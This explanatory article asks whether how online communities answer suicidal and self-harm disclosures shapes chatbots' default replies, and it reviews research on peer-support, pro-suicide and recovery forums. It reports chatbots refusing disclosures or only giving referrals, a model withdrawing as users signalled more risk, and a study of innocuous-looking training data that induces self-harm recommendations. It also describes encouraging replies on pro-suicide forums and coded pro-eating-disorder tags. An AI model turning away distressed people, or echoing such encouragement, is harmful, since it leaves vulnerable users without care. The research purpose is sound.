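# How crisis conversation norms in pretraining data shape a model's behavior toward distressed users

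## What is a model's default response to distress, and where could it come from?

A language model's default response to distress is how it replies to a person who reveals suffering when it has no special instructions for doing so. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I don't really want to be here anymore, and I haven't told anyone." The chatbot might offer sympathy and ask a question, give a helpline number, list coping techniques, or say that it cannot help. People who post such messages on the web get all of these replies, and some that are far worse, and language models learn from text on the web. Whether the habits of those online conversations shape a model's replies is still an open question. There is a good deal of indirect evidence but, so far, no direct test.

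Developers build a chatbot's model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus of web pages, books, code and other documents. The pieces are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. For a document made up of tokens x₁ to x_T, training adjusts the model's parameters θ so as to lower the quantity

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

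which shrinks as the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the text is kind, accurate or safe. Unless developers remove some documents or change how often they appear, a forum reply that helped somebody and a reply that hurt somebody count alike, token for token. Many developers end pretraining with midtraining, a late part that uses a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of text.

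Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text rather than holding a conversation. Given the evening message, it could produce a second paragraph by the same unhappy writer, a stranger's comment, the next line of a novel, or a sample reply from a counseling manual. The odds of each depend on what sort of page the message resembles. This makes base models hard to compare with chatbots. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), a study of distress-like language in models' own output, addressed this by supplying the first part of a reply and measuring how base and finished models continued it.

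Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations, on preferences between alternative replies, or on rewards for replies that meet some standard. At this stage, a company can teach the model a particular response to distress. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT is trained to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, which means 988 (the suicide and crisis line) in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and an international directory of helplines elsewhere. OpenAI describes this logic as "built into model behavior". A default response may therefore be something developers deliberately taught, something left over from pretraining, or a mix of the two that nobody has separated. It lasts only until a user or a business building on the model instructs the model to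 behave differently.

### Disclosures and requests

The evening message makes no request. It is a disclosure, meaning a message in which a person reveals distress, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Asking for self-harm instructions is a request for harmful information, which a model should withhold. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two kinds of message differ in the writer's intent and in the reply that suits them, and that refusing to engage with a disclosure can itself be a safety failure. The same criticism applies to a reply that only refers the person elsewhere, because someone who has just told a secret for the first time and gets only a phone number has had no response to what they said.

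An analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that models may turn away people in distress through the same mechanism they use to refuse dangerous requests, and may therefore confuse the two. The researchers took generic harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm, and located the pattern of internal activity that separates them. That pattern helped predict which disclosures a model would refuse.

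In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with user messages written by clinicians, a good reply recognizes the signs of distress, responds with well-judged empathy, de-escalates without endorsing harm, and connects the person to human help and to crisis services that exist where they live. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. They ranked honesty above warmth, and the more acute their condition, the less they favored having the chatbot escalate to crisis services. This preference does not show which reply keeps people safer, but it does mean that a default of immediate referral is least welcome to the people developers mainly intend it for.

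Disclosures and requests can also be hard to separate within a single conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a question that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else after an hour of despairing messages. In such cases, the company trains ChatGPT to refuse the dangerous part, de-escalate and guide the person toward support, so one reply has to address both the request and the disclosure.

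### How many people disclose suicidal thoughts to chatbots

The latest official figures date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that about 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* calculated that the 0.15% rate meant about 1.2 million people, based on the more than 800 million weekly users at the time. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) gave a figure of over 1.35 million by applying the 2025 rate to a 2026 audience of 900 million. OpenAI's 2026 post on the subject gave no new rate, and Varadarajan and colleagues were still citing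 the old one in November 2026.

These estimates are uncertain, as OpenAI warns. Rare events are hard to count because even a very good detector produces false alarms in numbers comparable to the true cases. If 15 in every 10,000 users express suicidal plans, a detector that finds all of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest will flag about 25 people, about 10 of them by mistake. The definition also leaves people out. Someone who writes that they don't want to be here anymore, without mentioning a plan, might not count toward the 0.15%, though the message could well fall within the broader measure that covers implicit signs.

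Most of the adults Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed were already in clinical care, and the most common reason they gave for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden other people. Barriers to care therefore do not seem to be the main reason people turn to chatbots.

The case of Sophie Rottenberg fits that description in part. Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR reported that neither her parents nor her best friend knew how much she was suffering, and that her therapist did not know she was suicidal. She had told ChatGPT, over months of conversation that fill nearly 1,800 pages. The chatbot recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to others. The log is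 not enough to establish whether she is right, and suicide rarely has a single cause.

It is also a poor sample of ChatGPT's default response, because Rottenberg was talking to "Harry", a therapist persona, and an instruction to act as a therapist changes the replies that follow. Rottenberg had taken the persona from Reddit, according to an episode of Stephanie Hepburn's podcast *CrisisTalk*. Forum text can thus reach a model through a persona that a user pastes into a chat, which affects that user's conversations, or through the training corpus, which can affect the replies everyone gets.

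Some people, however, credit ChatGPT with keeping them alive. In *Chatbots and Suicide* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025), the clinical social worker Stacey Freedenthal presents their testimony alongside the reported deaths. She concludes that nobody yet knows what proportion of suicidal users chatbots help or harm.

### From a community's habits to a model's reply

A conversation norm is a regular way of replying that a community enforces socially, whether or not anyone has written it down. For example, when a colleague mentions that her father has died, most people say they are sorry, and someone who asked about the will instead would be met with silence. Crisis counselors have such norms too. In the exchanges that *Adapting from Downturns* (2026) reproduces, counselors respond to a first statement of suicidal feeling by showing that they are listening and inviting the person to say more. Forums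 enforce their own norms through moderators, votes and rebukes. *LLUMI* (2026) describes strong moderation and settled expectations about appropriate replies on r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit community where people with suicidal thoughts support one another.

For norms like these to end up in a chatbot's default response, four things must hold:

1. Communities answer distress in distinct ways.
2. Their conversations enter the pretraining corpus.
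3. The model learns the norms as ways of replying.
4. Post-training keeps those ways of replying, or at least does not override them.

A particular community's norms might fail to shape a model's default response for four reasons. If every community answered a distressed message in much the same way, the model would have no particular community's norm to pick up. Developers might filter the forums out of the corpus. Their software might also strip out the page structure that shows who was answering whom, leaving posts without recognizable replies. Less obviously, a model could learn how a hostile forum talks without talking that way to a stranger in trouble. A base model can very likely write as a supportive peer, a hostile commenter or a counselor, given the right opening. Its default response is whichever of these it produces when the opening is simply a message to an assistant.

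Post-training might then replace what a model learned in pretraining, and it might also add to it. *Gemma Needs Help* found that post-training amplified distress-like language in Gemma, Google's family of open models. The finding concerns the emotions a model displays during frustrating tasks, so applying it to the way models treat distressed users is an inference. Still, it is a reason to think that post-training could create a bad default as well as suppress one learned in pretraining.

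For the same reason, a likeness between a chatbot's reply and a forum's reply is weak evidence that the chatbot learned it from forums. The phrase "you are not alone" appears in peer-support threads, on helpline websites and in self-help articles, and the people who write example conversations for post-training know it too. Asking the chatbot does not help either. When Freedenthal asked ChatGPT, it attributed overly agreeable replies to human responses in its training data. That explanation may be right, but ChatGPT generated it without being able to inspect the data.

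Open models are a better starting point because tests of a closed product can show what happened but not why. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of risk. The researchers chose it because its training data and code are public, according to *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, an announcement from Sentio, the organization behind the study. They did not identify the cause. The withdrawal could come from training to refuse, from the way people on the web back away from frightening posts, or from something else, and the test does not distinguish between these.

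### The experiment that is missing

Separating these possible sources would require an experiment in which researchers pretrain several models on text that is identical except for the crisis conversations. One corpus might include peer-support threads, another might leave them out, and a third might contain threads from communities that encourage self-harm. Every model would then go through the same post-training. Clinicians who did not know which model was which would rate the models' replies to disclosures of distress before and after post-training, to show whether any differences between the base models persist. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have done this.

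Several studies come close to answering this question, but each leaves out a different part. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) varied the pretraining data and measured how often attacks drew harmful output from the resulting models, which doesn't show whether a model answers a frightened person well. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) has the same limitation, but it does show that pretraining can instill a tendency in how a model responds, at least a tendency to avoid harmful completions. Its changes to pretraining cut the success rate of attacks on base models from 9.89% to 2.92% in one version and 1.01% in another, before any fine-tuning.

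Other studies train models on peer support conversations, but after pretraining. *LLUMI* collected replies from r/SuicideWatch, used community engagement to sort preferred replies from less preferred ones, and trained models on the resulting pairs. *Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026) post-trained models on peer support from Reddit communities. Before this training, its models recommended self-soothing and reframing for nearly every problem; afterward, each favored different coping strategies for different kinds of problems. Models can clearly learn a community's style of support when developers set out to teach it, but these studies leave open whether models also pick it up unintentionally from a few threads scattered through a vast pretraining corpus.

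*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the unintended case. It describes an automated search for small datasets, each with about 150 prompts and responses, that read like ordinary post-training data but shift a model's behavior on unrelated prompts. The search covered eight behaviors, including recommending self-harm, and found 6,575 such datasets. In 63% of trials, machine learning researchers who read a selection of them could identify a behavior the data would induce, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment concerns post-training, and the search rewarded datasets for having the effect, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary data has the effect by chance. But it weakens the assumption that if a model answers distressed people badly, the text responsible must be about distress.

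## How do people answer distress in online peer-support forums?

Much of the research on how strangers answer suicidal disclosures concerns r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum that opened in December 2008 and had more than 516,000 members by February 2025. Eight active volunteers moderate it, and no professional leads the discussion. *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces Through the Lens of Interpersonal Theory* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) covers 59,607 posts and 149,144 comments written there between May 2023 and February 2024. The comments were usually brief, with a median of 11 words, compared with 94 for posts. Posts drew 2.5 comments on average, and 19.5% drew none.

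### What people say in their replies

A single exchange can contain most of the common peer responses to distress. *The Effect of Moderation on Online Mental Health Conversations* (Wadden, August and colleagues, 2020) examined an app where people with similar troubles talked in small group chats. One user opened a chat by saying they wanted to hurt themselves. A stranger with no training joined, asked them not to, and invited them to talk about it. The stranger mentioned having the same struggle, suggested music or drawing, and asked whether the user had told anyone. When the user said they didn't want to burden friends and family, the stranger replied that those people cared and would want to help.

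Peers differ from professionals most clearly in sharing their own experience. *Exploring Self-Identified Counseling Expertise in Online Support Forums* (2021) found that peers replying to people seeking support favored "I", probably because they were describing similar troubles of their own, while mental health professionals favored "you", which keeps attention on the other person. One commenter on r/SuicideWatch said that life had got better since their own suicide attempt, but refused to tell others that it would get better for them. That reply also follows the forum's rule against false promises.

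Validation, or accepting a feeling as understandable, often takes only a few words. Shimgekar and colleagues list "that's okay" and "you're not alone" among the phrases that recur in r/SuicideWatch comments. *Wellness Impacts of Social Capital Built in Online Peer Support Forums* (Kilpatrick, Emery and colleagues, 2022) drew on interviews with 30 rural users of three moderated Australian forums. Interviewees said that meeting others with the same troubles relieved the feeling of being the only one.

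Those users also valued advice, and they trusted it more when it came from someone who had tried the medication or treatment. The guidelines of r/SuicideWatch, however, advise members against recommending particular therapies, self-help strategies or medications, all of which are ordinary topics on the Australian forums. Pretraining data that included both would therefore contain no single peer norm about advice.

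Referrals tend to come as encouragement from people who have used the service. One of the Australians had stopped leaving the house, and went to a doctor for a mental health care plan after people on the forum suggested it. Peers can also discourage people from seeking help. Marshall, Booth and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impacts of Online Mental Health Peer Support Forums*, reviewed 102 sources and interviewed 18 people who run or moderate forums. They concluded that readers become more willing to approach mental health services after reading good reports of them, and more skeptical after reading bad ones.

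Neither of the two large studies of r/SuicideWatch counted how often each move occurs. Researchers who count support online often sort it into five types: emotional, informational, esteem (expressing confidence in the person), network (telling them they belong among people like themselves) and practical help. According to the literature review in *Interpersonal Theory of Suicide as a Lens to Examine Suicidal Ideation* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the r/SuicideWatch study, emotional and informational support are the most common types in online health communities. That ranking covers health communities in general, so it may not hold for a forum whose guidelines discourage several kinds of advice.

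### Who talks to whom

The other large study, *Analysing Meso and Macro conversation structures in an online suicide support forum* (Joglekar, Velupillai and colleagues, 2020), examined who replied to whom rather than what they wrote. It compared 50,754 r/SuicideWatch threads with 49,773 threads that had reached Reddit's front page. Each thread was represented as a network in which users are points and replies are arrows from one user to another.

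Replies came faster on r/SuicideWatch than on Reddit's front page. In the median r/SuicideWatch thread, half of the connections between users were reciprocal, compared with 2.6% in the median front-page thread. The paths linking other users also ran through the original poster more often. In groups of three users, the original poster typically had separate exchanges with two people who replied. Groups in which those two also talked to each other were rarer than on the front page.

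Some of that contrast probably reflects thread size. The front-page threads averaged about 60 posts and the r/SuicideWatch threads about 8, and someone who posts once in a large thread rarely gets a reply. Joglekar and colleagues also note that they didn't read the replies, so a quick, mutual exchange could still be unkind. Still, the pattern fits peers' own descriptions of staying with one person.

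### How replies vary with the kind of risk

Shimgekar and colleagues studied whether people respond differently to different kinds of suicidal posts. They used the Interpersonal Theory of Suicide, which holds that suicidal behavior is most likely when a person feels cut off from others (thwarted belongingness), believes they are a burden (perceived burdensomeness), and has lost some of the fear of pain and death (acquired capability).

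To label the posts, the researchers turned each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close it was to sets of key phrases. Two of the conditions have two components each. Thwarted belongingness, for example, combines loneliness with a lack of reciprocal love, and a post's score for it was

(similarity to loneliness + similarity to lack of reciprocal love) / 2.

A post received a label if its score exceeded 0.60. Thwarted belongingness appeared in 13.7% of posts, perceived burdensomeness in 5.8% and acquired capability in 3.3%. The study calls the 2.5% of posts that showed all three "lethally suicidal". The term refers to the wording of the posts, since the researchers did not know what happened to the people who wrote them.

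The team then compared the replies using a standard program that counts words by psychological category. Replies to posters who felt like a burden used more tentative words (a normalized rate of 0.104) than replies to posters with acquired capability (0.085). Replies to the latter group contained more words about health and the past, and somewhat more words expressing sadness. In the quoted examples from this group, commenters urged the poster not to act and described their own attempts.

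Nearly all of these differences are statistically significant, but most are tiny, and with so many comments even a trivial difference is significant. Positive emotion, for instance, ranged only from 0.133 to 0.136. The figures for negative emotion are so close that the article's text and table differ on which group of replies had the most. The abstract reports deeper empathy and more self-disclosure in replies to high-risk posts, but the evidence is word counts and selected examples. Nobody rated the empathy of replies at each level of risk. The study also describes the groups as stages, although it compared posts by different people and didn't follow anyone from one stage to the next.

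### Measured empathy and matching style

The researchers did measure empathy in another part of the study, which compared peers' replies with those that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, wrote to 2,000 of the posts. A classifier gave the peers an average empathy score of 0.70. GPT-4o scored 0.65 when its prompt contained only the post, and 0.70 when the prompt also described the type of risk and the features of a supportive reply. The classifier was trained on people's reactions to news stories, so its scores may poorly reflect what a suicidal person would experience as empathy.

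*Aligning with Lived Experience* also measured linguistic accommodation, or how closely a reply matches the style of the post it answers. The method compares the proportions of pronouns, articles and other small grammatical words in the two texts, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Peers scored 0.89 and GPT-4o 0.97. Earlier research has linked accommodation to better support, and the paper cites a 2018 study by Sharma and De Choudhury on this relationship. But GPT-4o's higher score may partly reflect length. Given only the post, it wrote about 235 words per reply, while the peer replies in the comparison averaged 55, and the proportions in a longer text are more likely to be close to those of ordinary English.

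Peers wrote informally, told stories, and varied much more in their replies than GPT-4o, which was formal and analytical and often reused the same suggestions. Two psychologists on the research team read GPT-4o's replies to 200 posts and found none that were overtly harmful. But the model often recommended professional help even when posters described being let down by therapy. GPT-4o may have learned something about crisis conversations from forums like this one, but it did not adopt the length or tone of their replies.

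### Rules and practice

The written rules of r/SuicideWatch ban abuse, trolling and encouraging suicide. They also ban tough love and guilt-tripping, so a commenter may not tell someone to pull themselves together or ask them to think what their death would do to their mother. Many people outside the forum would consider both ordinary ways of showing concern, which makes this ban the clearest case of a norm particular to the community.

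Replies are less consistent in practice. Shimgekar and colleagues found pessimistic comments under the highest-risk posts, including some in which the commenter shared the poster's view that life was not worth living. Other replies generalized the distress or understated how serious it was. The researchers excluded posts that users had deleted or moderators had removed, so the dataset can't show how much rule-breaking moderators dealt with.

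Getting no reply can also do harm. Marshall and colleagues concluded in their review that people who get no answer, or an irrelevant one, feel ignored and become more isolated. One forum host recalled data suggesting that about half of users don't return if nobody replies within 24 hours. On r/SuicideWatch, 19.5% of posts received no comments, though this may overstate the problem because somebody could have answered privately. Silence is still common there, and a model trained to predict text can hardly imitate it, because the model always produces some reply.

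Wadden and colleagues' study gives the best indication of what moderators change. It compared 7,079 conversations from an unmoderated version of a peer-support app with 317 from the version that later replaced it, in which a trained psychology student was present in every chat. An automated classifier flagged 5.2% of messages as toxic in the unmoderated version and 1.0% in the moderated one. With moderators, users wrote about twice as many messages each, expressed sadness and anxiety more openly, and matched one another's style more closely. The unmoderated chats also contained some signs of predatory behavior, such as pressing people to share pictures.

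This was a natural experiment, and the researchers checked that the topics and the time of year didn't explain the results. But other things changed along with moderation. Eight months separated the two versions, most users of the second were new, and software rather than users chose which chat each person joined. Group chats also differ from forums, where a moderator may see a post hours after it appears.

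### What moderators do and when users feel safe

Forum moderators write posts as well as remove them. According to Marshall and colleagues' review, users feel heard when a moderator replies promptly, shows understanding, responds to the details of the post and invites the person to say more. In the Australian forums, moderators and volunteer peer mentors model the community's values, expecting members to adopt them and pass them on. They also exclude people who repeatedly break the rules.

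*Understanding Safety in Online Mental Health Forums* (Marshall, Caton and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 504 users of three moderated British forums and interviewed 42. Just over 56% felt safe posting about their experiences, and about 59% felt safe to say anything because nobody knew who they were. But 22% had felt distressed by posts they read, and 26% thought that discussing their mental health on the forum might make them feel worse. Interviewees felt safer when they could see that moderators acted quickly, when warnings let them skip difficult posts, and when other members wrote frankly about similar experiences without judging them.

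Moderators could also make people feel unsafe. One interviewee, who had written in distress about eating, received an email from a moderator enforcing a forum rule. The email read like a scolding from a teacher, didn't respond to what the interviewee had disclosed, and made the distress far worse. Another interviewee suggested that moderators could better handle a post that breaks the rules by explaining that the forum doesn't allow it, saying that they hope the person is all right, and offering help.

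The strictest response is to ban people in crisis immediately, which resembles a chatbot's refusal. A forum host interviewed for the 2024 review had worked for communities that did this, and thought it unfair to punish someone for reaching out. The review suggests that when moderators delete users' posts, those users may disguise what they mean or move to less restrictive forums, some of which treat self-harm as normal.

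### Why these studies can't show which replies help

In *The Language of Social Support in Social Media*, De Choudhury and Kıcıman (2017) studied people who had posted in 14 mental health communities on Reddit, but not on r/SuicideWatch, between February and August 2014. Over the next three months, 440 of these people posted on r/SuicideWatch. The researchers compared the comments this group had received earlier with those received by 440 others who did not post there.

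They treated every word or two-word phrase in a comment as if it were a medical treatment. For each phrase, a model used a person's earlier posts and comments to estimate how likely that person was to receive it. The researchers sorted people into ten bands by that likelihood, so that they could compare people who got the phrase with similar people who didn't. The estimated effect was

effect = Σₛ wₛ [P(later post | phrase, s) − P(later post | no phrase, s)],

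where s is a band, wₛ is its share of the people compared, and "later post" means posting on r/SuicideWatch. Two raters checked whether the people in each band really were alike, and the final analysis dropped the bands where they often weren't.

People who received a comment containing "gently" were 31 percentage points less likely to post later, while those who received one containing "pain and" were 58 points more likely. The raters then classified 200 comments containing the phrases with the most extreme results. Among comments with apparently protective phrases, 31% offered esteem support and 23% offered network support. Among those with apparently harmful phrases, 40% acknowledged what the person felt or had been through, and 23% offered information. Because the researchers selected comments for these phrases, the percentages don't show how common each type of response is overall.

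There are good reasons to doubt that acknowledging someone's pain makes things worse, even though the results suggest it at face value. People choose their words to suit the post they are answering, so a comment such as "I understand you are depressed" goes mostly to people who already seem depressed. The bands adjust for what people had written on Reddit, but they can't adjust for a lost job or an earlier attempt that nobody mentioned. De Choudhury and Kıcıman acknowledge this and decline to make strong causal claims.

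The team tested 11,278 phrases. Of the 20 that looked most protective, only two pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, fewer than chance alone would produce in so many tests. The apparently harmful phrases have much stronger statistics, but the people who later posted on r/SuicideWatch had received about 62,000 comments in total, compared with about 42,000 for the others, so they had more chances to receive almost any phrase. The effects also look larger than they would in ordinary life because the sample was built so that half the people in it later posted on r/SuicideWatch, compared with only about 1.5% of users in the underlying data.

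The outcome in this analysis, posting on r/SuicideWatch, can mean either that someone has become suicidal or that someone who was already suicidal has asked for help. A comment that persuaded a person to seek support there would therefore count as harmful.

The other studies have the same basic limitation, because none assigned replies at random and almost none measured how the person fared afterward. Marshall and colleagues describe the results of trials of whole forums as mixed. In one review of online peer support for young people, only two of six studies reported a benefit, and many such programs combine a forum with other material. *LLUMI* ranked replies by community engagement, which measures what a community approves of, and that may or may not be what helps.

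### The norms of peer support

What the studies can establish is how people in moderated forums usually reply, or try to:

1. They speak from experience, in the first person, and promise no more than that experience supports.
2. They accept the feeling without judging it, and they avoid tough love and guilt.
3. They keep the conversation on the person who posted, ask questions and reply again.
4. They suggest things that worked for them, although r/SuicideWatch discourages recommending specific treatments or self-help strategies.
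5. They encourage the person to tell someone or see a professional, and they keep talking when they do.
6. They write briefly and informally.

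## How do pro-self-harm and recovery communities talk about the same distress?

Replies to a distressed person can open with the same sentence in moderated peer-support forums, pro-self-harm communities and recovery communities. Members of moderated peer-support forums try to accept the person's feelings without judging them. Pro-self-harm communities, which present suicide, self-injury or disordered eating as acceptable or desirable, do the same but also accept what the person plans to do. Recovery communities, whose members help one another stop harming themselves, accept the feelings but discourage acting on them.

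### Forums that treat suicide as a choice

Forums that treat suicide as a personal choice are older than the Web. Their members call them "pro-choice", while prevention groups tend to see them as pro-suicide. In *Representing suicide*, Marsh, Winter and Marzano (2021) observed discussions on such a forum and on Reddit. When someone on the forum disclosed a plan, commenters usually expressed sympathy for the person's situation and past, hoped they would find peace with whatever they chose, and wished them luck.

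Commenters made an exception for plans likely to traumatize a bystander, which they almost always opposed, often imploring the person to reconsider. But they were asking the person to change the plan rather than to stay alive. Reddit users also mentioned the trauma to bystanders, but as a reason not to act at all, and many offered to listen.

Members of these forums see suicide as a universal right and prevention as naive and oppressive. *Internet Pathways in Suicidality*, a review, argues that this position also gives them an identity by setting them apart from mainstream society. If so, their distrust of professionals may be partly a sign of belonging and partly a response to bad care. Members deny that they encourage suicide. They say they also help people recover or find treatment, and that their reasons for wanting to die come from their lives offline. Marsh and colleagues think researchers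 have been too quick to dismiss such accounts. Their study describes typical replies but doesn't count how often each occurs.

In *Predictors of psychological improvement on non-professional suicide message boards*, Niederkrotenthaler, Gould and colleagues (2016) coded 1,182 threads from seven boards, four of them pro-suicide. On the pro-suicide boards, people replying tended to show more signs of suicidality when the first poster showed more. This correlation, which was weaker on the other boards, may mean that members deepen one another's despair, or only that people in a similar state gather in the same threads.

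Friendship can make attitudes that reinforce suicide more persuasive. In the interviews reported in *Using the internet for suicide-related purposes*, young people described online companions who listened and had been through similar things. These companions could also pass on such attitudes. One interviewee wrote a long post arguing that suicide isn't selfish, and was delighted when a popular user shared it, because it meant that people understood.

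### What bystanders wrote in one Swedish thread

Encouragement can also be hostile. In October 2010, a 21-year-old man announced on a large Swedish general discussion forum that he intended to end his life and broadcast it. He died that afternoon. Westerlund, Hadlaczky and Wasserman (2015), in *Case study of posts before and after a suicide*, analyzed the 638 posts made before a moderator closed the thread that day.

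Before he acted, 13 other people wrote 21 posts. Seven of the posts encouraged him, and two more accused him of faking, in effect daring him to prove otherwise. Together, these are the nearly half of posts that the study describes as encouraging. Three people wrote another seven posts trying to dissuade him or get him to talk about his life. He wrote that he was starting to change his mind, and the researchers think the supportive posts had affected him. Some participants traced his internet address and called the emergency services, who arrived too late.

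The other 608 posts were written during and after his death. Of the 344 that expressed an attitude toward it, 49% called it tragic, terrible or shocking, and 24% found it exciting, interesting or funny. Only 95 posts discussed prevention. In 62% of those, the writer thought somebody could have stopped him, while the rest said others could not or should not interfere. The thread's moderator also opposed interfering. Of the 110 posts about responsibility, 49% blamed other participants for goading him or for doing too little.

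A single thread can't show how often bystanders behave like this, and the forum was not a pro-suicide community, but the thread does contain two kinds of dangerous reply. Some participants mocked the man or refused to believe him, and an outsider would immediately recognize those posts as cruel. The first reply only wished him luck, which members of a "pro-choice" forum might do out of kindness.

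### Eating disorders and coded vocabulary

Pro-eating-disorder communities present disordered eating as a lifestyle rather than an illness, and some have changed their vocabulary to avoid moderators. *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. After Instagram blocked searches for some of these communities' tags and attached warnings to others, members responded by altering the spelling, and the variants grew more elaborate over time.

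Participation and support for disordered eating were 15% to 30% higher around the altered tags, and the posts there expressed more self-harm and vulnerability. A fixed list of forbidden words will therefore miss some of the most harmful posts. The difference doesn't show that moderation made anyone worse, since people who learn a new spelling are probably more committed to begin with.

### How self-harm becomes ordinary

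Self-injury boards are harder to classify than pro-suicide forums because support and normalization often occur in the same thread. A 2006 study led by Janis Whitlock of Cornell University analyzed more than 3,200 posts on 10 boards, according to TechNewsWorld. The *Correction* to a later review puts informal support, the most common type of exchange, at 28.3% of posts. Another 9.1% dealt with concealing self-injury, and about 6% asked for techniques.

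The best-documented example is SharpTalk, a temporary forum that British researchers ran for 14 weeks in 2009. *Building an online community to encourage communication and collaborative learning*, by Owens, Sharkey and colleagues, describes how they recruited 77 people aged 16 to 25 with experience of self-harm, along with 18 health professionals and students, hoping the two groups would learn from each other. The professionals hardly posted. Some later said they had worried about saying the wrong thing or being liable for it. The young people built the community without them, with help from moderators.

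Forum members regularly urged one another to resist self-harm. When one wrote about a strong urge a few days before graduating, another who was graduating the same day proposed that they both hold off. They also steered each other toward care. One member needed medical attention but was scared to see a doctor after a recent bad experience, and another told them to ring the practice back and insist on being seen that day. Many members had long histories of frustrating encounters with professionals, but they hadn't turned against treatment and were keen to talk to the professionals on the forum.

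*A Systematic Review of Social Media Use* (Dyson, Hartling and colleagues, 2016) summarizes research on the SharpTalk forum, where members spoke of self-harm as a routine activity and suggested ways of being "safe". *Problem presentation and responses on an online forum for young people* (Smithson, Sharkey and colleagues, 2011) found that members often gave unsolicited advice, most of it mundane and cautious. On another message board covered by the review, replies to descriptions of harmful behavior tended to minimize how serious it was.

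This can happen without anyone wishing harm. People come to these boards partly to escape shame, and a shocked reply would bring it back. A calm reply avoids that, but it may also suggest that nothing much is wrong.

Some communities also expect members to prove that their suffering is real. Dyson and colleagues found that groups accepted people whose self-harm seemed to come from "real" problems rather than a wish for attention. Members often acknowledged advice and then rejected it, perhaps because a problem with an easy solution would look less authentic. One SharpTalk member said bigger sites felt competitive, as if you had to be doing worse than everyone else to be accepted. Young women interviewed for *Young Australian Women's Views on Peer Support for Self-Harm* described the same pressure, and some had seen peers romanticize silent suffering.

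*Online discussion forums for young people who self-harm* (Jones, Sharkey and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of members of the SharpTalk forum. Only four of 46 respondents agreed that belonging to a self-harm support forum makes people self-harm for longer, though there was no consensus on the question. Respondents had visited SharpTalk an average of 148 times, compared with 24 for those who didn't respond, so the survey mostly reflects people who liked the forum. Only two respondents thought a self-harm forum didn't need moderators.

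### How recovery communities reply

Recovery communities let people describe their distress but restrict posts that could help or encourage someone to act on it. *The Suicidal Self in Cyberspace* (2021) examined 2,119 posts on a large peer-run forum whose principle is "Do no harm, promote no harm". Members may talk about past and present suicidal feelings, but they may not post specific plans, share methods, look for partners or encourage anyone else's plans. Moderators, who are former members, edit out material that could trigger others and give penalty points for violations, and members who reach twelve points lose their membership.

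Members of this forum see recovery as actively working on their own and other people's mental health, alongside formal treatment. They tell one another that every life has value, including their own, and that caring for others can be a reason to stay alive. Many explain suicidal feelings as a split between a true inner self and the self they show to others, an explanation the study contrasts with the medical model of suicide. A community that doubts psychiatry is therefore not necessarily pro-suicide.

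Content warnings let people speak openly and let readers decide whether to read on. SharpTalk's rules banned graphic details and explained when to label a post as potentially "triggering", meaning likely to make someone feel like self-harming. Smithson, Sharkey and colleagues (2011), in *Membership and boundary maintenance on an online self-harm forum*, found that young members challenged posts that seemed out of line or gave health care advice more often than moderators did. Marshall and colleagues suggest that deleting comments about self-injury makes a forum feel safer to some members, but the people who wrote them may feel that they have lost a place to ask for support.

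Accountability to the group can help people stop. Dyson and colleagues describe members who felt that relapsing would let down those who had encouraged them. The same feeling could make a relapse harder to admit, though the review doesn't report whether it did. Milestones also have mixed effects. In *Investigating How People Who Self-harm Evaluate Web-Based Lived Experience Stories*, focus groups read a story whose narrator counted the days since last self-harming and called them "clean". Some participants felt the word implied a moral judgment and found it devaluing.

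Recovery can take years, and it often happens on platforms that also host harmful communities. In *Recovery Amid Pro-Anorexia*, Chancellor, Mitra and De Choudhury (2016) followed more than 10,000 Tumblr users who identified themselves as having anorexia. They estimated that only half would show signs of recovery after four years. They looked for these signs in users' posts, so the estimate may miss people who recovered and left.

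### What the reviews conclude

Both of the main systematic reviews found benefits and harms. Dyson and colleagues included 26 studies of young people discussing or viewing self-harm on social media, and most of the studies were about discussion forums. They found encouragement, belonging and advice on stopping, along with normalization of self-harm, tips on hiding it and discussion of suicidal plans. In one study, 41.8% of respondents said that joining an online group had reduced their self-harm, but there was no comparison group, so this doesn't show that joining caused the reduction.

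*A systematic review of the relationship between internet use, self-harm* (Marchant, Hawton and colleagues, 2017) covered 46 studies and classed the internet's influence as negative in 18, positive in 11 and mixed in 17. Harm was most closely associated with internet addiction, heavy use, and sites containing self-harm or suicide content. These counts are a crude guide to the effects of conversations, because many of the studies measured time online rather than what people wrote, and one counted as positive because it found no significant link between internet use and suicidal thoughts.

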